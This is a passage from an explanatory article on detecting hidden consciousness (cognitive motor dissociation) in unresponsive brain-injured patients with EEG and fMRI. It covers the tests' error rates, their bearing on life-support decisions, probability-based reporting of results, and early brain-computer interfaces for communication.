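Claassen's findings therefore have little replication outside Columbia. None of these teams both repeated his protocol and followed patients for a year. None found a significant association between CMD and recovery, but their samples were too small to rule one out.

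### Why a negative result is weak evidence

The test can miss a patient who is able to respond. In the four patients with more than three recordings in the 2019 study, only 6 of 26 recordings were positive (23%). If each recording had an independent 23% chance of detecting such a patient, two recordings would detect 41% of them and five would detect 73%. The median patient had two. The true rate per recording may be lower, because this group includes only patients with at least one positive result.

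Repeated testing can detect responses that a first test did not. In Copenhagen, Zarifkar and colleagues detected a response in four of seven patients in a minimally conscious state minus on the first test, and in two of the other three when they retested them. Claassen recommends starting early and testing at several points, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center.

More sessions cannot help a patient who doesn't understand the words. Claassen has unpublished data on brain-injured patients who are conscious and can respond to commands given in other ways, but have difficulty with spoken language. He said in a statement from Columbia University Irving Medical Center that these patients were significantly less likely to test positive. His group is developing versions of the test that do not depend on language. The effect of sedation is harder to quantify. In Boston, Edlow and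 colleagues found no relation between the level of sedation and responses, but with 16 patients they could have detected only a very strong relation.

Patients whose abilities are already known give a more direct measure of how often tests miss a response. Besides the unresponsive patients in the six-centre study, Bodien and colleagues tested 112 who visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly, and detected a response in only 43 of them (38%). The rates depended heavily on which tests a patient had:

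| Tests used | Positive among unresponsive patients | Positive among patients with visible responses |
|---|---|---|
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |

The first row applies to a hospital that uses EEG alone. There, the test missed almost four in five patients with visible responses. Claassen's version may do better, because the six centres used different tasks and analyses and most of their patients had old injuries. Of the 18 patients with visible responses whom they tested within 28 days of injury, 10 were positive.

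Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tasks are more demanding than a bedside command. To produce a detectable signal, the patient has to remember the instruction and keep following it for minutes, whereas an examiner may need to see only one or two movements. The centres had also designed their analyses to avoid false positives, which meant missing more responses.

In the same data, EEG and fMRI hardly agreed on which patients were responding. The kappa coefficient, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.02 and 0.04. If both tests detected the same ability, patients who were positive on one should have been positive on the other noticeably more often than chance. Bodien and colleagues propose that awareness fluctuated between the tests or that the two methods measure somewhat different things. False positives could also lower the agreement, and some of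 the extra cases among patients who had both tests may reflect a second chance to test positive.

### The search for causes and simpler markers

Doctors could interpret a negative EEG with more confidence if they knew which injuries produce CMD. In 2023 Eva Franzova and colleagues at Columbia compared brain damage on structural MRI scans from 107 patients, 21 of whom had CMD. According to MedLink, they used bi-clustering, which groups patients and injured regions at the same time, to look for patterns of damage shared by the patients with CMD.

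Damage to the cortex on both sides of the brain occurred in patients with and without CMD. The groups differed deeper in the brain. According to a summary by Medflixs, patients with CMD and deep injuries seemed to have working connections between the thalamus and the cortex, but a failure in the anterior forebrain mesocircuit, a set of loops linking the frontal cortex, the thalamus and the basal ganglia. If so, their brains could process the command but not turn it into movement. This fits the damage that Fernández-Espejo found in her single patient, though the failure was at a different site.

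Claassen says in a statement from Columbia University Irving Medical Center that hospitals without staff trained in the EEG method might be able to use MRI to pick out patients for further testing, but that this needs more research. The 86 patients classified as not having CMD probably included some whose responses the EEG had missed. That would make differences between the groups harder to detect, and a screening rule learned from these labels could repeat the test's mistakes.

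In 2025 the Columbia group reported in *Nature Medicine* that well-formed sleep spindles, another candidate, were associated with both CMD and recovery. Spindles are bursts of EEG waves, about a second long, that circuits between the thalamus and the cortex generate during sleep. An ordinary overnight EEG can record them without any commands, so a patient who can no longer understand speech could still show them. Spindles can help forecast recovery, but they cannot show that a patient has understood anything, because they also occur in sleeping people who are following no instruction.

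## Using the result in decisions about life support and in communication

According to Birch, families usually have to decide about life support in the first two weeks after a serious brain injury. Claassen's group tests its patients in the same period. The family's decision depends heavily on what the doctors expect. If the doctors expect little recovery and the family agrees to stop the ventilator, the patient usually dies, and nobody finds out whether the doctors were right.

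### How a poor forecast can come true

Researchers in the field worry that a poor forecast can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose that 100 patients have a poor forecast, and that 20 of them would recover if treatment continued. Doctors and families stop treatment for 75 of the 100 without knowing which ones would have recovered. On average, 15 of the 20 die and five recover. The recovery rate in the hospital's records is then 5%, and doctors who consult those records will be more pessimistic about the next such patient.

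About 70% of deaths in neurological intensive care follow a decision to withdraw life support, according to *Consciousness in Neurocritical Care Cohort Study Using fMRI and EEG (CONNECT-ME)*. The share was the same in a study of Canadian trauma centres published in 2011. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* reports that 32% of the patients with serious brain injuries in that study died, so roughly 22% of all the patients died after withdrawal. In the more recent Boston study, from 2025, all ten deaths followed withdrawal. Some of these patients would have died anyway. Egawa and colleagues note that early withdrawal is common in many countries even though experts still debate how accurately doctors can predict recovery.

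According to Forgacs, six of the 16 patients with activation in Claassen's 2019 study died, four after withdrawal of life support and two after progressing to brain death. All six had developed further complications after the EEG detected activation, so the doctors may have had good reasons to expect a worse outcome. If the four had stayed on treatment, between 7 and 11 of the 16 patients (44% to 69%) would have reached level 4 on the GOS-E.

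Forgacs gives no such breakdown for the patients without activation and does not mention whether doctors and families knew the EEG results. If withdrawal of life support was more common among patients without activation, it accounts for part of the difference in recovery. If families continued treatment because they heard about a positive result, the test contributed to the recoveries it seemed to predict.

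### Whether to act on the result now

Supporters of using these tests now can point out that doctors and families must otherwise decide about life support from a bedside examination, which cannot detect CMD. A family that continues treatment can reconsider later, but death is irreversible. Adrian Owen, whose group published a study of awareness after acute brain injury in 2024, says in Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientists use brain activity patterns to reveal thoughts of brain-injured patients* (2024) that families almost always want to know the results because they want to be sure that "everyone has gone the extra mile".

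The European Academy of Neurology's 2020 guideline recommends using EEG and fMRI "whenever feasible" and basing the diagnosis on the highest level of consciousness that behaviour, EEG or fMRI indicates. Using the highest level reduces missed responses but adds false positives. If EEG and fMRI each had a 5% false-positive rate and erred independently, about 10% of patients with no hidden response who had both tests would test positive on at least one. The palliative care specialist Hawkins (2026) writes in *Can she hear me?* that many professional societies now recommend routine assessment for CMD.

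Few hospitals can follow that advice. Massachusetts General Hospital offers CMD evaluations to patients clinically, according to Mass General Brigham. Columbia was therefore slightly too sweeping when it described methods of identifying CMD as "still not available outside of research studies" in an October 2026 statement, carried in Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026).

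One reason for caution is that a positive result can give families false hope. More than half of the patients with activation in Claassen's studies did not reach level 4, and Hawkins estimates that 15 to 30% of patients with CMD never regain consciousness. Families who wait may also lose the option of stopping the ventilator, which usually leads to a quick death while the patient depends on it. Once the patient can breathe unaided, the remaining choice may be to stop feeding and fluids, which leads to a slow death that relatives often find very distressing to watch.

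The outcome of disconnecting a ventilator can be uncertain. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed Karen Ann Quinlan's parents to have hers disconnected, after Fred Plum, the neurologist who had helped describe locked-in syndrome, testified that she had lost her "cognitive sapient" state. She continued to breathe without the ventilator and lived until 1985.

The law can make a false positive more harmful. Birch writes that American courts are much less willing to approve withdrawing life support from a minimally conscious patient than from a vegetative one, so a mistaken result could commit someone to years of treatment they would have refused. British guidance puts less weight on that distinction.

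Some families hope for a response as a sign of recovery, while others would take it to mean that the patient is suffering and might then choose to withdraw life support. A false positive could therefore shorten a life as well as prolong one. This weakens the case that accepting more false positives to avoid missing a conscious patient is the cautious choice.

Hawkins argues that these patients may feel fear and anxiety as well as pain, and that they lack the distractions other people use to cope. She proposes considering pain relief for all unresponsive patients, whatever the EEG shows, while weighing it against the drowsiness it can cause. Talking to patients and playing them music also don't require a test result.

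Hawkins finds little professional guidance on how to tell families about cognitive motor dissociation (CMD). Brian Edlow and the ethicist Joseph Fins have argued that doctors may share an individual result if they also explain how often the test is wrong. Even experts can misstate the numbers, as Hawkins does when she writes that patients with CMD were "over four times more likely" to become independent, mistaking the study's odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities.

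A positive result seems a good reason to postpone withdrawing life support and examine the patient again, but not to promise recovery. Patients with a positive result who began to follow commands in hospital typically did so within a week, so even a short delay could be informative. A negative result is too weak to justify withdrawal. The decision is hard when waiting would outlast the period in which withdrawal could lead to a quick death.

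### Activation and consciousness

Claassen's *Some People Who Appear to Be in a Coma* describes Maria Mazurkevich, a 30-year-old woman with a brain haemorrhage, whose parents ask whether she can hear them. EEG activation in such a patient would show that her brain distinguished between two commands, but a further argument would be needed to show that she was aware of them.

Some evidence suggests that sleeping people's brains can respond appropriately to a spoken task, although the sleepers later report that they were unconscious. Birch cites this as a reason to doubt that such responses show consciousness. He notes, however, that the experiment relied on readiness potentials, which are signals that precede a movement, and that critics have questioned such measurements. Forgacs adds that the 2019 study has no direct evidence that the patients' EEG signals reflected true understanding of language.

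Doctors already accept a squeeze of the hand as evidence of consciousness, so one reply is that they should also accept the brain activity behind an attempted squeeze. This is a fair comparison if the activity does come from an attempt. But a squeeze is the action the doctor asked for, whereas any consistent difference between the EEG after "keep" and after "stop" can produce a positive result on Claassen's test. An EEG response like that of healthy people imagining the movement would be closer to a squeeze.

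Activation still makes consciousness more probable, as Birch argues, provided that conscious patients are more likely to respond than unconscious ones. To deny that condition, one would have to hold that consciousness plays no part in causing people to act on what they hear. How much more probable is hard to estimate, because it depends on how often unconscious patients respond, and researchers have no independent way to establish which patients are unconscious. Activation also does not show what the patient experiences, which could be close to ordinary awareness or brief and fragmentary.

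A lack of activation is even weaker evidence, because these tests miss many patients who visibly follow commands. Hawkins describes an fMRI study in which one patient had no detectable response but later recovered enough to tell the researchers that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

For this reason Hawkins favours what the philosopher Matthew Braddock calls "precautionary personhood", the principle of treating every such patient as conscious when in doubt. This is a sensible rule for pain relief and for how staff talk at the bedside, but it does not help a family decide about life support, because it applies equally to every patient.

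### Reporting a probability instead of yes or no

A patient with a p-value of 0.049 and one with a p-value of 0.0001 both count as positive, though the evidence for the second is far stronger. Birch proposes that the software instead report the probability that the patient was responding.

The calculation uses the Bayes factor, the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. A p-value alone does not determine the Bayes factor, which also depends on how strong a signal responding patients produce. But under certain assumptions it sets an upper limit:

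largest Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. If a patient is not responding, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the patient is responding, small p-values are more likely, and the formula assumes that the p-value's probability density is k × p^(k−1) for some k between 0 and 1. It uses the k that makes the observed p-value the strongest evidence of a response.

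The clinician supplies a prior, the probability of a response before the EEG. In the 2019 study, 16 of 104 patients tested positive. Subtracting five for false positives leaves 11, so 10% is a reasonable prior, or odds of 1 to 9. A p-value of 0.05 gives a Bayes factor of at most 2.46, which raises the odds to at most 0.27 to 1, a probability of 21%.

| p-value | Largest Bayes factor | Highest probability from a 10% prior | Highest probability from a 25% prior |
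|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 21% | 45% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 61% | 82% |
| 0.001 | 53.3 | 86% | 95% |

The software would then translate the figure into standard wording, using a scale adapted from one the British government uses for intelligence assessments. In Birch's sample report, a limit of 62% becomes "at most moderately likely", with a warning that a conscious patient may fail to respond.

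The table shows that, with a 10% prior, a patient whose "positive" result only just passes the usual threshold is still probably not responding. It also shows how much depends on the prior. If doctors used the 25% found by Bodien and colleagues, the limit for a p-value of 0.05 would more than double. Birch wants doctors to stay near the highest realistic estimate of how common CMD is, and to discuss the prior with the family. He restricts their choice because a doctor who entered a prior of 0.1% would get a limit of only 5% from a p-value of 0.001, and the pessimism that the test is meant to correct would override the result.

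The formula needs two repairs before a hospital could use it. It gives a valid limit only for p-values below about 0.37, a restriction Birch does not mention. Above that point its output rises again, so a p-value of 0.9, which is no evidence of a response, would give a factor of 3.9. The software would have to set the factor to 1 for all p-values above that point.

Repeated sessions are a harder problem. Birch proposes multiplying the limits from all of a patient's recordings, but after the first repair no limit is below 1, so a negative session can never count against a response. With a 10% prior, one session at p = 0.05 and seven with no evidence of a response would still give a limit of 21%. In a patient who never responds, chance alone increases the product by an average of about 16% per session. After 20 sessions, it would typically raise the same 10% prior to a limit of nearly 70%.

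Negative sessions could count as evidence if researchers estimated how often responding patients test positive. In the four patients with the most recordings in 2019, 23% of sessions were positive. If that rate held for all responding patients, and non-responding patients tested positive 5% of the time, a positive session would multiply the odds that a patient is responding by 4.6, and a negative one would multiply them by 0.81. One positive and seven negative sessions would then leave a prior probability of 10% almost unchanged. The 23% is a rough estimate from very few people, but this approach gives an actual probability instead of an upper limit such as "at most 61%", which a family may well take to mean 61%.

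Even an accurate probability that the patient is responding to commands would give the family only part of what they want to know. Relatives who fear that the patient is suffering may care most about this probability, while others mainly want to know the chance of recovery.

### From detecting a response to controlling a tone

A patient who can respond to a command might be able to use the response as a signal. Claassen's group first tried this between September 2019 and February 2020, with 18 intensive care patients and five healthy volunteers (Eliseyev, Gonzales and colleagues, *Development of a brain-computer interface for patients in the critical care setting*). A voice told them through earphones to keep opening and closing the right hand to make a beep faster, and to stop to make it slower. A computer analysed the EEG ten times a second and sped up or slowed down the beep accordingly.

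Each person had one or two five-minute training sessions. For the first three minutes, the program used the known command to partly correct its own errors, so that patients would not become frustrated. A ten-minute test without correction followed. All five volunteers controlled the tone, as did 5 of the 14 patients who could follow commands at the bedside. None of the four unresponsive patients did. One of the five successful patients was paralysed in all four limbs, whereas the EEG of the others could have contained signals from actual movement.

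To test whether each person's result could be due to chance, Eliseyev and colleagues compared it with the results of 1,000 models trained on shuffled labels, and required a p-value below 0.001. But they shuffled the labels of heavily overlapping one-second stretches of EEG, while each command lasted 15 to 50 seconds. Neighbouring stretches resemble one another, so the ten minutes of EEG contain less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated stretches would. Goldfine and colleagues had raised a similar problem with Cruse's analysis. Shuffling whole command periods would have been a stricter check.

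In October 2026 the group reported in the journal *Brain* on 41 unresponsive patients it had tested within days of their arrival in hospital. Thirteen (32%) controlled the tone, according to a German news report, *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (Lenz, 2026). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 47%. The 13 included every patient in whom a separate test had detected CMD, and they later regained consciousness and independence more often than the rest. The earlier failure of all four unresponsive patients does not contradict this result, because at a success rate of 32%, all four would fail about one time in five.

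The agreement between the two tests is encouraging, because patients with real CMD should do well on both. But if CMD was about as common as in the 2019 study, about six of the 41 had it, and roughly seven others controlled the tone without it. The training and feedback may have helped patients whom the standard test misses, or some may have been more alert during the tone task. Some of the successes could also be false positives. At a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about two successes among 41 non-responding patients, and at the pilot's threshold of 0.001 almost none, if the calculation is sound. Columbia's announcement does not give the threshold or the number of patients with CMD.

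Participating patients and their relatives told the researchers the system was helpful and suggested using a loved one's voice for the instructions. Claassen calls it "only a first step" in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026).

### What it would take to answer a question

In the tone task, the computer has a record of what the patient should be doing at every moment and can add up the evidence over several minutes. When a nurse asks whether a patient is in pain, only the patient knows the right answer. If the system read a single answer correctly 70% of the time, asking five times and taking the majority would raise the accuracy to 84%, and asking 11 times would raise it to 92%, provided the errors were independent. Few patients with a recent brain injury could stay attentive for that long.

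One of the two signals in the tone task is doing nothing, so if trying to move the hand meant "yes" and resting meant "no", a patient who fell asleep would appear to answer "no", even to a question about continuing treatment. An earlier fMRI study avoided this by giving each answer its own task. The patient imagined playing tennis for "yes" and moving around his house for "no", and answered five of six questions about his life correctly, according to *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury*. If neither pattern of brain activity appears, the researchers know they have no answer. Asking questions with known answers, such as the names of relatives, also lets them measure how reliable the system is for that patient.

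An EEG test's success in healthy people is a poor guide to how well it will work in patients. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes an EEG system in which people answer by concentrating on a spoken "yes" or "no", which worked for 17 of 18 healthy volunteers. Among seven severely disabled patients, two with the motor neurone disease ALS controlled it perfectly, two others with ALS performed at chance, and three with locked-in syndrome could not control it.

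Consent to treatment requires much more than a reliable "yes". The patient has to understand the risks and alternatives, and doctors have to be able to check that understanding. Most of these patients tire quickly and their attention fluctuates, so Hawkins expects that only a small subset will ever be able to consent in this way. Yes-or-no answers also reveal little about a patient's inner state, as Mass General points out.

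Claassen wants patients to be able to tell staff whether they are hungry or in pain. This is a more realistic goal, partly because mistakes would do less harm. A nurse who gets a doubtful answer about pain can ask again later or treat the pain anyway.
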